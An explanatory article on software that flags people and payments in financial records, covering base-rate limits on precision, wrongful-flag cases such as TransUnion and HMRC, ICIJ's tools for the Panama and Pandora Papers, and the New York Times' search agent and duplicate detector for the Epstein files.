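# AI analysis of financial records in corruption investigations and state surveillance

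## Financial records, the tools that read them and how flags go wrong

Machine analysis of financial records is the use of software to search bank statements, company registrations, public contracts, tax files and similar records. It flags people, payments or contracts that deserve a closer look, but a flag is not a finding of wrongdoing. The software ranges from fixed rules that a clerk could apply by hand to large language models, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. Journalists use such analysis to trace hidden wealth, auditors to choose which contracts to inspect, banks to watch for money laundering, and governments to check on taxpayers and benefit claimants.

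All these users rely on much of the same technology. The OECD's *Anti-corruption & public integrity*, a survey of government AI by the association of mostly wealthy states, lists a Lithuanian tool for spotting corruption risks in EU funds, a European system that looks for anomalies in company ownership across 44 countries, and a British system that checks welfare claims for inconsistencies. The OECD also points out that software can examine every transaction in a set, where auditors used to take samples. The central question is therefore whether software that exposes hidden wealth also makes it easier to watch everyone's money. Bulk financial surveillance means examining the financial records of many people who are not individually suspected. Whether a tool amounts to that depends first on which records its users can get.

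### Who may see which records

Leaked files come from insiders or hackers, as with the Panama Papers of 2016. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, runs *Aleph*, a large search platform for such material. Anyone can search its public records, but only accredited journalists can open its archive of leaks. Its successor, Aleph Pro, appeared in December 2025 with about 250 datasets. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Aleph Pro Tutorial*, each leaked or hacked dataset goes through an ethical review of its public interest. OCCRP sets its own rules for access and review.

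Many countries make company registers, court files and procurement notices public, but the law can still limit how public records are processed by computer. Finland makes personal tax data public. Two companies there published the income and assets of 1.2 million people, first in a newspaper and then through a service that sent a named person's details by text message on request, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression. The Finnish authorities prohibited publication on that scale. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by fifteen votes to two that the ban did not violate freedom of expression, as Voorhoof (2017) reported in *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland*. Publishing public records in bulk can therefore be unlawful even where looking up one person's record is allowed.

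Bank and tax records are confidential, and officials obtain them in two main ways. The first is compulsory reporting. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and file suspicious activity reports on dealings that might indicate money laundering, tax evasion or other crime. The second is a request to the bank. Two Italian residents learned from their banks that the tax authority had asked for their account details and transaction histories, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Privacy and tax information powers*. In *Ferrieri and Bonassisa v. Italy* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italian law gave officials "unfettered discretion" over such requests and so breached the right to privacy. Italy needs specific rules on when officials may request records, with judicial or independent review.

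The Tax Justice Network's *The European Court of Human Rights has upheld the weaponisation of privacy* (2026) objects to the ruling on the grounds that officials wanted only banking data, not medical records, private messages or photographs. But banking data can also reveal sensitive information, such as payments to a clinic or a political party. The court objected to the absence of limits, and a law with proper limits would still let tax officials obtain banking data.

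### From a scanned letter to a flag

In an invented example, a leak contains a scanned letter in which Mr. Anton Varga asks a bank in Limassol to move €480,000 from Larkfield Trading Ltd to an account in Greece. Software has to process the letter in several stages before anyone can call it suspicious.

Text recognition comes first and turns page images into characters that a computer can search. Failures are easy to miss because documents that the software cannot process never appear in the search results. Britain's Serious Fraud Office noticed in February 2025 that searches in its evidence software were missing documents because of formatting problems, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4. Lawyers had already asked prosecutors in 2024 how possible faults in how the office's software handled punctuation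 and text encoding might have affected current and past cases.

Extraction then picks out the useful items. OCCRP's *Named Entity and Pattern Extraction* describes how the older Aleph does this. One model identifies the language, and another, trained for that language, labels Anton Varga as a person and Larkfield Trading as an organisation. The software removes the "Mr." and maps Limassol to Cyprus. A fixed pattern catches the Greek account number, since international account numbers follow a set format, and another classifier discards strings that probably aren't names. Aleph keeps people, companies, countries and identifiers such as phone and account numbers but discards other quantities, so the €480,000 is lost. An investigator who wants sums needs an extra pattern or a language model. OCCRP also warns that its name models, which were trained on general web text, find a smaller share of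 the names in structured listings, a real weakness because so much financial data comes in tables.

The next step is entity resolution, or deciding whether two records refer to the same person or company. For example, a tool may have to decide whether an Anton Varga listed by the government as a member of a road-building committee is the Anton Varga in another record. *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the guide to OpenSanctions' database of sanctioned people and politicians, describes a common method. A broad search collects candidates, then a formula scores each one, and by default a score of 0.7 or more counts as a match. Even a year of birth greatly reduces false matches. Comparing records across writing systems produces more errors. OCCRP's own matching code, alephdata's *followthemoney-compare* (2021), is trained on users' past decisions about whether two records matched, and it gives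 common surnames less weight.

The software can now draw a network linking Varga to Larkfield and Larkfield to the Greek account. If the account belongs to a builder that won a contract from the committee, the network links the official to the contractor. Brazil's tax service used a similar program, ContÁgil, in the Car Wash corruption investigation. It reportedly did in an hour what took an inspector a week, though U4 also notes false positives and more alerts than staff could handle.

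Ranking puts the strongest-looking leads at the top of a queue for a person to review. In Varga's case, the reviewer would open the letter, compare birth dates, find out what the payment was for and ask him about it. In OpenAleph, an open-source offshoot of Aleph, users confirm or reject each proposed match, and its *Cross-Referencing Data* calls the matches "suggestive, not definitive".

### Rules, classifiers and language models

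A fixed rule is written in advance and always gives the same answer for the same data. The account-number pattern and the $10,000 reporting threshold are both fixed rules, and the matching method that OpenSanctions now recommends is a large collection of them. Anyone who can see a fixed rule can work out why it flagged a particular person.

A trained classifier derives its formula from labelled examples, so it inherits any flaws in the labels. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of laundering through insurance, explains that developers usually train models to predict suspicious activity reports because confirmed money-laundering cases are scarce. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce the suspicions of compliance staff, including the mistaken ones. Brazil's MARA project, which scores individual civil servants for corruption risk, learned from the cases of people the authorities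 had already caught and punished. Critics cited by U4 say that it concentrates on agencies with strong internal oversight and overlooks corruption elsewhere.

Language models take instructions in ordinary words and can work on free text without being retrained for each task. A language model that plans and runs its own database queries is called a search agent. Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption charity, has used language models to sort records of lobbying meetings, and its Tomni AI platform can extract each suspicious transaction and its value from a set of documents. Language models can also produce plausible statements with no basis in the documents, so a reviewer needs the original page beside the answer. *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), a research briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), warns that opaque tools make evidence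 harder to trace and that language technology still works best in English.

### Why most flags can be false

Two figures describe how well any of these systems performs. Recall is the share of all the items sought that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the system was looking for. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the population searched. With recall r, base rate b and a false-alarm rate f (the share of innocent items that the system flags anyway),

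precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose that one system has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and that its owners run it on two invented populations.

| | Public contracts | Account holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number searched | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Base rate | 1% corrupt | 0.1% offenders |
| Items sought | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| True flags | 900 | 9,000 |
| False flags | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Precision | about 15% | under 2% |

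Roughly one in six or seven of the contract flags is correct. An audit office could accept that rate, since inspecting an honest contract takes little more than some staff time. About one in 56 of the flags on account holders is correct, and half a million innocent people are under suspicion.

The second base rate is realistic. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025), a paper on detecting launderers who split large sums into small transfers, notes that typical datasets mark fewer than 0.1% of observations as laundering. People tend to forget the base rate when they hear how accurate a test is. INFORMS (2025), the American operations-research society, illustrates this with a disease that 1% of people have and a test that is 99% accurate. If the test is equally accurate for sick and healthy people, half of the positive results are false.

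Better software helps, but for half the flags on account holders to be correct at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that an analyst spends an hour on each alert. At that rate, the 508,500 flags in the example would occupy some 300 people for a year. To limit the workload, the study sets the threshold high enough for 90% precision and then measures recall. Many launderers may escape at that threshold.

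Narrowing the search raises precision more than most improvements to the software do. Suppose a tip points to one ministry with 2,000 contracts, a fifth of them corrupt. The same system would produce 360 true flags and 80 false ones, a precision of about 82%. Machine analysis therefore works best for an investigator who already has grounds for suspicion and worst for an agency that screens everybody. All these calculations assume a base rate of corruption, but nobody knows the true rate because undetected cases are missing from the count. For the same reason, recall outside a test is always an estimate.

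### Three kinds of error

A flag on Anton Varga could go wrong in three ways. The match could be wrong because the man in the letter is a different Anton Varga. The match could be right but the payment misinterpreted, because the €480,000 was the price of a flat. Or the payment could be as odd as the software indicated, but a prosecutor could treat the flag as proof and freeze his accounts without further inquiry.

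The credit agency TransUnion wrongly matched thousands of people to the US government's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other sanctioned people. Its Name Screen product compared only first and last names, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused credit to Sergio Ramirez because Name Screen had wrongly matched him to the list. A class action followed on behalf of 8,185 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

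Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), matched Child Benefit claims against travel records to find parents who had moved abroad and were still drawing the benefit. In its pilot, it flagged absences of more than 12 weeks. HMRC mostly matched the records to the right people but misread what they had done. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the records show an intention to travel, and that they remain even if the trip is cancelled. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such case, in which a family's child had a seizure at the departure gate. Residents of Northern Ireland who flew out and came home overland through Ireland also appeared never to have returned.

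In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a current British job, which removed 12% of the matches. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments immediately. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the investigated matches were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the auditors accept that the two stages are hard to compare. Even so, in 59% of the cases HMRC confirmed that the claimant was eligible or dropped the case after a payroll check.

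American tax investigators treated a correctly flagged pattern of deposits as proof of a crime. Splitting up cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 report is an offence in the United States called structuring, and prosecutors must show that the depositor knew about the report and meant to evade it. A run of $9,900 deposits could be structuring or a restaurant banking its takings. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general for the tax service, found that agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits to seize money and usually interviewed the owners afterwards. The auditors could determine the source of the funds in 278 sampled investigations, and 91% of these involved legally obtained money. Structuring is illegal even when the money is lawful, but the seizure programme existed to disrupt criminal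 enterprises. In 54 cases the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that agents had considered them. The tax service largely stopped pursuing legally earned money in October 2014.

The harm a false flag does depends on what happens next. In a reporter's notes, it may waste an afternoon. Rosie, a Brazilian program that checks the expense claims of members of congress, posts its suspicions on the social network X and invites the public to confirm or refute them, so voters see the claim at the same time as the politician. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in the TransUnion case. SCOTUSblog reported that the 1,853 people whose credit reports had gone out to businesses could sue over the false alerts, but the other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in the company's files, could not. When HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026, it began giving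 claimants a month to prove that they live in Britain before stopping their payments.

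## Offshore leaks from the Panama Papers to automated passport detection

The Panama Papers are the internal files of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies for clients around the world. An offshore company is one registered in a country where its owner neither lives nor does business. Owners often choose such a country because its register does not name the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. An anonymous source gave the 11.5 million files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a Washington-based organisation that coordinates reporting across borders. ICIJ and more than 100 media partners began publishing in April 2016.

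The Pandora Papers followed in October 2021, with 11.9 million records from 14 firms in the same business. ICIJ's method was "almost the same" as before, according to *Inside the Pandora Papers*, an interview about the project. The main technical addition was a set of trained classifiers, which ICIJ needed because the second leak was much more disorganized.

### Making the Panama Papers searchable

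ICIJ's *Wrangling 2.6TB of data*, an interview with Mar Cabra, then head of its data unit, describes how ICIJ made the Panama Papers searchable. The files arrived in batches. Most were emails and database files, but many were PDFs and scanned images. ICIJ ran Tesseract, an open-source text-recognition program, on millions of documents. At ten seconds a file, three million files would take one computer about a year, so the team rented 30 to 40 temporary servers and ran them in parallel. About 99% of the material ended up in the search index, which would leave some 115,000 files unsearchable.

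A search index lists every word and the files that contain it. Reporters searched the index through a web page built on Blacklight, software normally used for library catalogues. They could upload a list of their country's politicians and get back a spreadsheet of matches, including near matches such as a surname written first or a middle name in between. More advanced users could search for digit patterns like those in passport numbers. These searches followed fixed rules, and a match meant only that a name occurred somewhere in the files.

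ICIJ also built a network database. Mossack Fonseca's client database had not arrived in its original format, so two programmers reconstructed it from codes in the documents. They loaded it into Neo4j, which stores people and companies as points and the relationships between them as lines. A reporter could click on a person to see the connected companies, or search for everyone within two steps of that person. These searches help because the shareholder of an offshore company is often another company, and there may be several more companies between it and the owner.

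More than 370 journalists used a private social network, which ICIJ had adapted from dating-site software, to share what they found. When a Spanish reporter found the footballer Lionel Messi in the files, every partner learned of it through the network.

### Sorting the Pandora Papers

The Pandora Papers leak contained 2.94 terabytes of files from 14 firms. Some firms filed documents by client, some by office, and some with no apparent system. Only about 4% of the files were tables. Some PDFs ran to more than 10,000 pages, with the one form that named a company's owner somewhere inside. ICIJ's account of its methods, *Pandora Papers*, explains how staff turned this material into a single list of companies and their beneficial owners.

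Spreadsheets were the easiest to process, since staff could merge them and remove duplicates. Short programs extracted the details from PDFs with a regular layout. For long, mixed documents, staff looked through the pages by hand to find the useful tables, then used the machine-learning tools Fonduer and scikit-learn to find and separate the same kinds of form elsewhere. People still had to check and clean the results. Computer Weekly's *Pandora Papers*, based on interviews with the team, describes handwritten forms as the worst case, and staff had to type those in. Because 4 May and 5 April can look identical in a birth date, staff also checked random samples from each firm to learn which date format it used. The finished list covered more than 27,000 companies and 29,000 beneficial owners, from 11 of the 14 firms.

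Another classifier helped reporters avoid false matches. Offshore firms research their clients, so their files contain many news articles, Wikipedia pages, sanctions lists and reports from World-Check, a commercial screening database. A search for a president's name would return these files even if the president had never been a client. ICIJ used machine learning to tag them so that reporters could exclude them from searches.

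Identifying politicians took longer. Reporters searched for names, then compared passports and birth dates with property records, company registers and commercial databases. ICIJ discarded some false positives, and the remaining names went through two rounds of fact-checking. The final list included more than 330 politicians and senior officials, 35 of them current or former national leaders. A separate study of more than 200 American trusts relied on people to identify the trusts' creators, beneficiaries and assets.

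The sorted files also let outsiders count, for the first time, the suspicious activity reports filed by Alcogal, a Panamanian law firm whose clients included nearly half of those politicians. The firm had filed 109 reports, 87 of them only after authorities or journalists had publicly linked the clients to alleged wrongdoing.

### How the passport detector works

Offshore firms keep copies of their clients' passports, which often identify the real client behind a company and give a date of birth that helps tell apart people with the same name. Reporters used to look for passports by searching for phrases such as "date of expiration" or for files with names like passport.jpg, which could take weeks. These searches missed scans with other file names and scans too poor for text recognition, and they returned many unrelated documents containing the same phrases.

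In 2025 ICIJ described a tool, built with OsloMet University and the broadcaster NRK, both in Norway, that automates most of this search. It first converts each page into an image. An object-detection model called YOLO then searches the image for a passport and marks its position. The standard version of YOLO detects everyday objects, so the Norwegian team spent months labelling documents from ICIJ and retraining the model to find passports. They also adjusted the threshold at which the model reports a detection.

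When the model finds a passport, a specialised text-recognition program reads the machine-readable zone, the two lines of characters at the foot of the photo page. These lines have a fixed format, so the program can extract the holder's name, nationality, date of birth and passport number. The whole tool processes up to 500 pages a minute on a computer with a 16-gigabyte graphics processor. Journalists check the detections before anyone uses them.

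ICIJ estimated that the model found every passport page in the test (100% recall) and that 14% of the images it flagged were something else (86% precision). In one investigation, the data team started with more than 110,000 documents and used Datashare, ICIJ's search platform, to select the 75,000 that contained images. The detector flagged about 1,000 images as passports. Different journalists reviewed each one three times. After the team removed duplicates and pages without country information, about 500 unique passports remained.

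If the 86% estimate held, about 860 of the 1,000 detected images showed real passports, and the count fell to 500 mainly because some 360 of those were duplicates or lacked a country. Passports would then have been about as rare in these documents as corrupt contracts were in the previous section's invented example, where the base rate was 1% and precision only 15%. The detector was far more precise because it raised few false alarms, around 140 in 75,000 documents, or less than 0.2%. Passport pages look much alike worldwide, whereas corrupt contracts have no standard appearance, and a reviewer can tell in seconds whether an image shows a passport.

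The recall estimate is less reliable than the precision estimate. A new leak may contain faint photocopies or odd angles that were rare in the test images. Three rounds of review cannot catch a passport the model missed, because the reviewers see only what the model flagged. To measure recall on a new leak, someone would have to check a sample of the pages the model did not flag.

ICIJ has published the tool's code but withholds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to guard against membership inference attacks, which test whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Models often produce slightly more confident outputs for items they were trained on, so someone with the weights and a scan of a client's passport could try to find out whether that passport was among the leaked documents. An offshore firm might use the answer to work out which files had leaked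 and who had had access to them. Without the weights, outsiders cannot test the recall and precision figures themselves. ICIJ has said it may share its training method so that other newsrooms can build detectors from their own documents.

### Resignations and trials

The first effects of the Panama Papers were political. Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur David Gunnlaugsson, resigned within days after the leak revealed that he and his wife had owned a company in the British Virgin Islands. Pakistan's Supreme Court removed Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in 2017 over his family's foreign properties, and a year later a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for corruption. *Panama Papers*, Transparency International's ten-year assessment, notes that in 2023 the Supreme Court overturned the Panama ruling against him.

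Criminal cases took longer and had mixed results. In June 2024 a judge in Panama acquitted all 28 defendants, including Jürgen Mossack, a founder of the law firm Mossack Fonseca, in a money-laundering trial over shell companies used in scandals in Brazil and Germany, according to ICIJ's *Panama Papers trial concludes with all defendants absolved of money laundering charge*. The judge rejected much of the electronic evidence because it failed the rules on authentication and chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence and when. In ICIJ's *Panama’s new president labels Panama Papers a ‘hoax’* (2024), the Panamanian lawyer Carlos Barsallo blamed the prosecutors, since the authorities had obtained many of the documents themselves when they inspected the firm's offices. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in full in August 2026, according to Panamá América's *Justicia panameña confirma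 absolución en caso 'Panama Papers' y Lava Jato* (2026).

A German court reached the opposite result with Christoph Zollinger, a former partner in the same firm. In April 2026 it convicted him of aiding and abetting tax evasion and sentenced him to one year and nine months on probation, according to ICIJ's *Former co-owner of Panama Papers law firm convicted*. The case involved 50 offshore companies and an estimated €13 million in lost tax. Zollinger had admitted the charge, and prosecutors had dropped a separate charge of forming criminal organisations.

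In July 2026, Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million to New York's financial regulator, which had accused it of withholding information about its ties with Mossack Fonseca (Cota, 2026, *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations*).

The Pandora Papers have led to fewer completed cases so far. A Spanish court fined the football coach Carlo Ancelotti and gave him a one-year suspended sentence for tax fraud, after the files revealed offshore firms that concealed his income from image rights. ICIJ's annual report for 2025, *Ordinary Systems, Extraordinary Harm*, lists that case and the guilty plea of Douglas Edelman, a Pentagon contractor, in one of the largest American tax-evasion cases. An international task force formed in response to the earlier leaks led the Edelman investigation. In June 2026 an anti-corruption authority in Cyprus referred the country's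 former president, Nicos Anastasiades, to prosecutors for alleged abuse of power (Starkman, 2026, *Cyprus anti-corruption watchdog refers former president to prosecutors*). Many governments also promised laws to reveal company owners, though several have since weakened or dropped them.

### How much money governments recovered

Governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion in taxes and fines as a direct result of the Panama Papers, according to a count that ICIJ published in April 2025 and repeated at the tenth anniversary in 2026. ICIJ and its partners sent dozens of information requests to tax and judicial authorities. When officials gave a range, ICIJ used the lower figure, and it left out money that governments only expected to recover, such as $172 million in Ecuador. The true amount is probably higher, since American authorities never supplied figures and several countries do not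 record which leak led to a payment.

The total revenue that governments have recovered as a result of the Panama Papers has not grown since 2021, when ICIJ published *Panama Papers revenue recovery reaches $1.36 billion as investigations continue*. Sweden, France and Belgium have each collected much more since then, but some other governments have corrected their figures downwards.

CBC News' *Panama Papers leak has led to nearly $2B in recouped taxes* (2025) used the same ICIJ tally but gave a larger total, $1.86 billion, almost certainly because CBC, which is Canadian, converted the sums into Canadian dollars. It gave $297 million for France and $250 million for Spain, where ICIJ gave about $208 million and $175 million. These figures and the total are each about 1.43 times ICIJ's, which matches the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollar that spring. Milénio Stadium's *Panama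 Papers spur billion-dollar global tax windfall, with $15M found in Canada*, a Canadian report on an earlier version of the tally, had also converted the sums into Canadian dollars.

Confusing assets with tax can produce a much bigger error. When a tax authority finds a hidden account, it has to work out how much of the money is taxable, send a demand, defend the demand in court and then collect. News reports may quote a figure from any of these stages, and in India those figures differ widely.

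*Rs 20,000 crore in undeclared assets identified through Panama Papers* (The Indian Express, 2021) reported that Indian officials had identified Rs 20,078 crore (a crore is ten million) in undeclared assets by June 2021. In early 2026 the same newspaper reported that officials had brought Rs 14,601 crore in undisclosed offshore investments to tax, of which about Rs 13,800 crore, or $1.4 billion, related to the Panama Papers. An Indian minister gave a similar figure in March, Rs 14,636 crore for the Panama, Paradise and Pandora Papers together, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Officials have assessed these sums, but Ritu Sarin, an editor at The Indian Express, told ICIJ that the government had yet to collect them.

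By ICIJ's 2025 count, India had collected $17.4 million after examining more than $1.6 billion in assets. That is about one cent per dollar examined, though it is not a collection rate, because tax is rarely due on an asset's full value. Adding the $1.4 billion to ICIJ's total would more than double that total by including money that no government has received.

Canada's figures have a similar gap. Its federal tax agency has assessed $83 million in taxes and penalties but does not track how much of that it has collected. By April 2025, the agency had filed no criminal tax-evasion charges over the Panama Papers.

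### What the software contributed

The leak was indispensable, because no program could have searched records that Mossack Fonseca kept private. The search tools also mattered, because the leak was so large. One person spending a minute on each of the 11.5 million files would need about a century of full-time work. Four hundred reporters could divide the files and finish in about three months, but a Spanish reporter might not recognise the name of an Indian official. To avoid such misses, every reporter would have had to read every file. With the search index, reporters in each country could check their own list of names against the whole leak.

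Little of this was AI in the current sense. In ICIJ's 2019 essay *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Crack More Panama Papers Stories*, Marina Walker Guevara, then its deputy director, wrote that journalists had done "the great majority of the thinking" on the Panama Papers while technology organised and filtered the documents. She also described the main weakness of keyword search: reporters typed their queries one by one, based on what they already knew, and may have missed stories as a result. Newsrooms have since turned to language models for that problem, as The New York Times did with the Epstein files.

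Trained classifiers cannot be credited with most of the money recovered so far. The $1.3 billion recovered came from the Panama Papers, where the main tools were text recognition, an index and a network database. For the Paradise Papers of 2017 and the Pandora Papers together, ICIJ counted at least $76.4 million from seven countries. This comparison does not prove that classifiers are useless, because those two investigations are more recent and some of their cases are still open. The passport detector did not contribute to the original stories because it did not yet exist.

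Differences between countries show how much the results depended on the authorities. Sweden had recovered $19.3 million by 2021 and more than $237 million by mid-2024 from the same leak, although ICIJ had not changed how it processed the data. An official at the Swedish Tax Agency said staff had learned a lot from the Panama leak and used that knowledge on later ones. The trials in Panama and Cologne concerned the same law firm, and the Panamanian case failed partly because of how prosecutors had handled their evidence.

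The best-supported conclusion is that search software let a few hundred reporters use a leak of this size within a year. Reporters identified the people in the files, and tax officials used the names to collect payments. Faster tools have shortened the time needed to prepare leaked files. Pierre Romera, ICIJ's chief technology officer, told Computer Weekly that a large leak that once took months to prepare could now be ready in about 15 days. The audits and court cases that follow still take years.

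### People who had broken no law

Owning an offshore company is usually legal, and many people in the files had done nothing wrong. ICIJ's own article *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* (Medina, 2026) says that much of what the Pandora files revealed was lawful. Critics can reasonably object that the leaks exposed the private finances of people who had broken no rule, using records they had given their lawyers in confidence.

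ICIJ has a good answer where politicians are concerned. Jordan's King Abdullah II secretly acquired property worth well over $100 million, including houses in Malibu and London, while his country went through austerity and high unemployment. Voters and taxpayers can have an interest in such facts even if no law was broken, and legislators can hardly decide whether to close a loophole if nobody knows who uses it.

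That argument does not extend to the doctors and small-business owners who also appear in the files. ICIJ left such people out of its Pandora stories because there was no public interest in naming them. Before publication, it checked every fact and figure and gave the subjects of its stories a chance to respond. Romera's *Pandora Papers*, a set of slides on the project, says that ICIJ sent letters asking for comment a month ahead. He credits the fact-checking for ICIJ never having been sued, although few private people could afford to sue, and those not mentioned in any story have little to sue over. Readers could see redacted copies of selected documents, but only ICIJ and its partners could check a story against the full files.

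The public database is harder to defend on these grounds. ICIJ has never released all the Panama files, but in 2016 it planned to publish the names and addresses of those behind more than 200,000 companies, including shareholders, directors and intermediaries. Cabra argued that because tax havens sell secrecy, there is "great public value" in showing who is behind the companies. The resulting Offshore Leaks Database now covers more than 810,000 offshore entities. It lists people whom no reporter has investigated, and can include private people whom ICIJ would leave out of a story. The site carries a disclaimer that offshore companies have legitimate uses and that a listing does not imply wrongdoing.

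The disclaimer helps a reader who looks up one name, but it helps less when a program compares the database with a long list of customers. Such comparisons became easier in 2025, when ICIJ opened a connection that lets users match their own data against the database. A bank could use it to find clients with hidden companies. The bank could also repeat the mistake that lost Sergio Ramirez his car loan, by turning away someone who shares a name with a stranger in the database.

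## The New York Times search agent for the Epstein files

Jeffrey Epstein was an American financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. He knew politicians, bankers, professors and royalty, and after his death many people wanted to know who had helped him and what they had received in return. In November 2025, the Epstein Files Transparency Act required the US Justice Department to publish its records on him. The largest release came on 30 January 2026. According to the department, it contained more than three million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images, and brought the total to nearly 3.5 million pages.

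Because the Epstein files were public, any reader could check a news story against the original document, which was impossible with most of the Panama Papers. But the Epstein files were less reliable than a law firm's own records. The department included everything the public had sent to the FBI and warned that some of it might be fake, so a reporter could quote and cite a page correctly and still repeat a false claim.

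The department spread the files over more than 25,000 web pages, and engineers at The New York Times needed about ten hours to load most of them into the paper's own search tool. About two dozen journalists started with lists of people and places they already connected with Epstein. *How The Times Is Digging Into Millions of Pages of Epstein Files* (Healy, 2026) reports that the journalists had seen 2 to 3 percent of the material after two weeks. Kirsten Danis, the paper's investigations editor, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that the main difficulty was finding things nobody knew to look for. ICIJ's keyword searches had the same problem.

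### From a question to a cited report

*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the search agent the Times built to help reporters search the files. A prototype received its first question on 1 February, two days after the files were released. For a week, staff ran reporters' questions through it by hand and pasted the answers into a shared document. On 9 February, they gave reporters direct access to the Engine.

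The Engine searched three collections: the January release together with earlier material from Congress and the courts, the paper's own archive, and a feed of headlines about Epstein from other news organisations. Many pages in the release contained photographs or screenshots that a text search would miss. The team used an image-detection model to extract these and a language model that accepts images to caption each one.

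Suppose a reporter asks what the files contain about a certain person and how much of it is new. A language model turns the question into three queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases:

1. The first query selects pages from the Justice Department's releases that contain the person's name or a variant of it. It leaves out pages that a separate program has marked as duplicates.
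2. The second finds articles in the Times archive that mention the name, with the newest at the top.
3. The third looks for the name in other organisations' headlines.

The Engine runs the queries separately. The language model then combines the results into a report that cites the documents and has a section on existing coverage. A reporter could get the report by typing only a name.

Most chatbots that answer questions about documents run a fixed search and write an answer from the passages it returns. The Engine's model instead wrote new SQL queries for each question. Anyone who knows SQL can read these queries, which makes some failures easy to trace, such as if the model left out a nickname.

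Other failures are built into the method. The sample query that Nguyen and colleagues published searches for a string of letters, so it would return pages about everyone with the same name, and the reporter would have to work out which person each page was about. The check on outside coverage searches only headlines, so a fact that a rival paper had reported halfway down an article could still look new.

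Some reporters asked the Engine to find financial transactions that nobody had reported. The release included bank records as well as emails, and the Engine could compare its findings with earlier coverage. Others asked it to map the people around a name, build a timeline of two people's contacts or find coded language in Epstein's messages. One request was to identify the author of an anonymous document by comparing its style with other writing in the files. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many financial requests succeeded, though finance is among the subjects of the published stories.

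The Times told its reporters not to trust any statistical claim from the Engine. Totals would have been especially risky in financial work, since a payment may appear in several copies of the same email and a program that added up every mention could count it several times.

### How the duplicate detector works

The release contained many duplicates. In its letter to Congress, the Department of Justice explained that offices had shared files over the years and that it had deliberately collected too much. New releases also repeated old pages under new serial numbers. Without a way to recognise copies, reporters could think they had discovered a page that had been public for years.

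The Times called its duplicate detector Diff. It uses a Google model to turn each page's text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Diff also makes a 64-digit fingerprint of the page's appearance by recording whether each spot on a coarse grid is brighter than its neighbour. Rescanning the page at a different brightness or resolution changes this fingerprint little.

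To compare two pages, Diff calculates how similar their texts are and how similar their fingerprints are. Identical texts or fingerprints get a 1. The overall score is

s = (text similarity + image similarity + 1) / 3.

The added 1 gives a defined score to blank pages, which have no text or pattern to compare. Diff marked two pages as duplicates if they scored 0.92 or more, so their text and image similarities had to add up to at least 1.76. If the wording was identical, the image similarity could be as low as 0.76, which meant a crooked scan could still match its original.

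The formula changes when the software can't read any text on a page. If only one of two copies has readable text, their score can't exceed 2/√6, or about 0.82, even when they look the same, so Diff would never mark them as duplicates.

Pages that share a template cause the opposite problem. Two monthly statements from the same bank account might have text and image similarities of 0.90 each (both figures are invented). Their score would be 0.93, so Diff would call them duplicates even though they list different payments. Nguyen and colleagues found that different records on the same form were a common kind of false match, and many financial records are forms.

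### What its mistakes cost a reporter

After the main rush, the team tested Diff on the January release. They matched each of about 2.7 million pages with the page most similar to it, sampled 400 pairs, and had one person judge whether the pages in each pair were true duplicates. From this they estimated the results for the whole release at three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
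|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.92 (used by the Times) | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

At 0.92, Diff marked about 630,000 pages, nearly a quarter of the release. Its precision was 0.28, so about 450,000 of those pages were not exact duplicates. It also missed roughly 29,000 exact duplicates. These counts are approximate because the sample was small, and the precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.35. The annotator had to set aside blank and fully redacted pages, which made up 18% of the population.

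The low precision is partly due to base rates. At the loosest threshold, Diff marked almost every page and 8% of the matches were correct, so only about one page in twelve had a true duplicate as its nearest neighbour.

A missed duplicate looks like a new page, and a reporter may spend an hour on it before discovering that the paper covered it years ago. A false match can do more damage because the sample query removes marked pages from the results, so the reporter doesn't see the page and has no reason to suspect that it exists.

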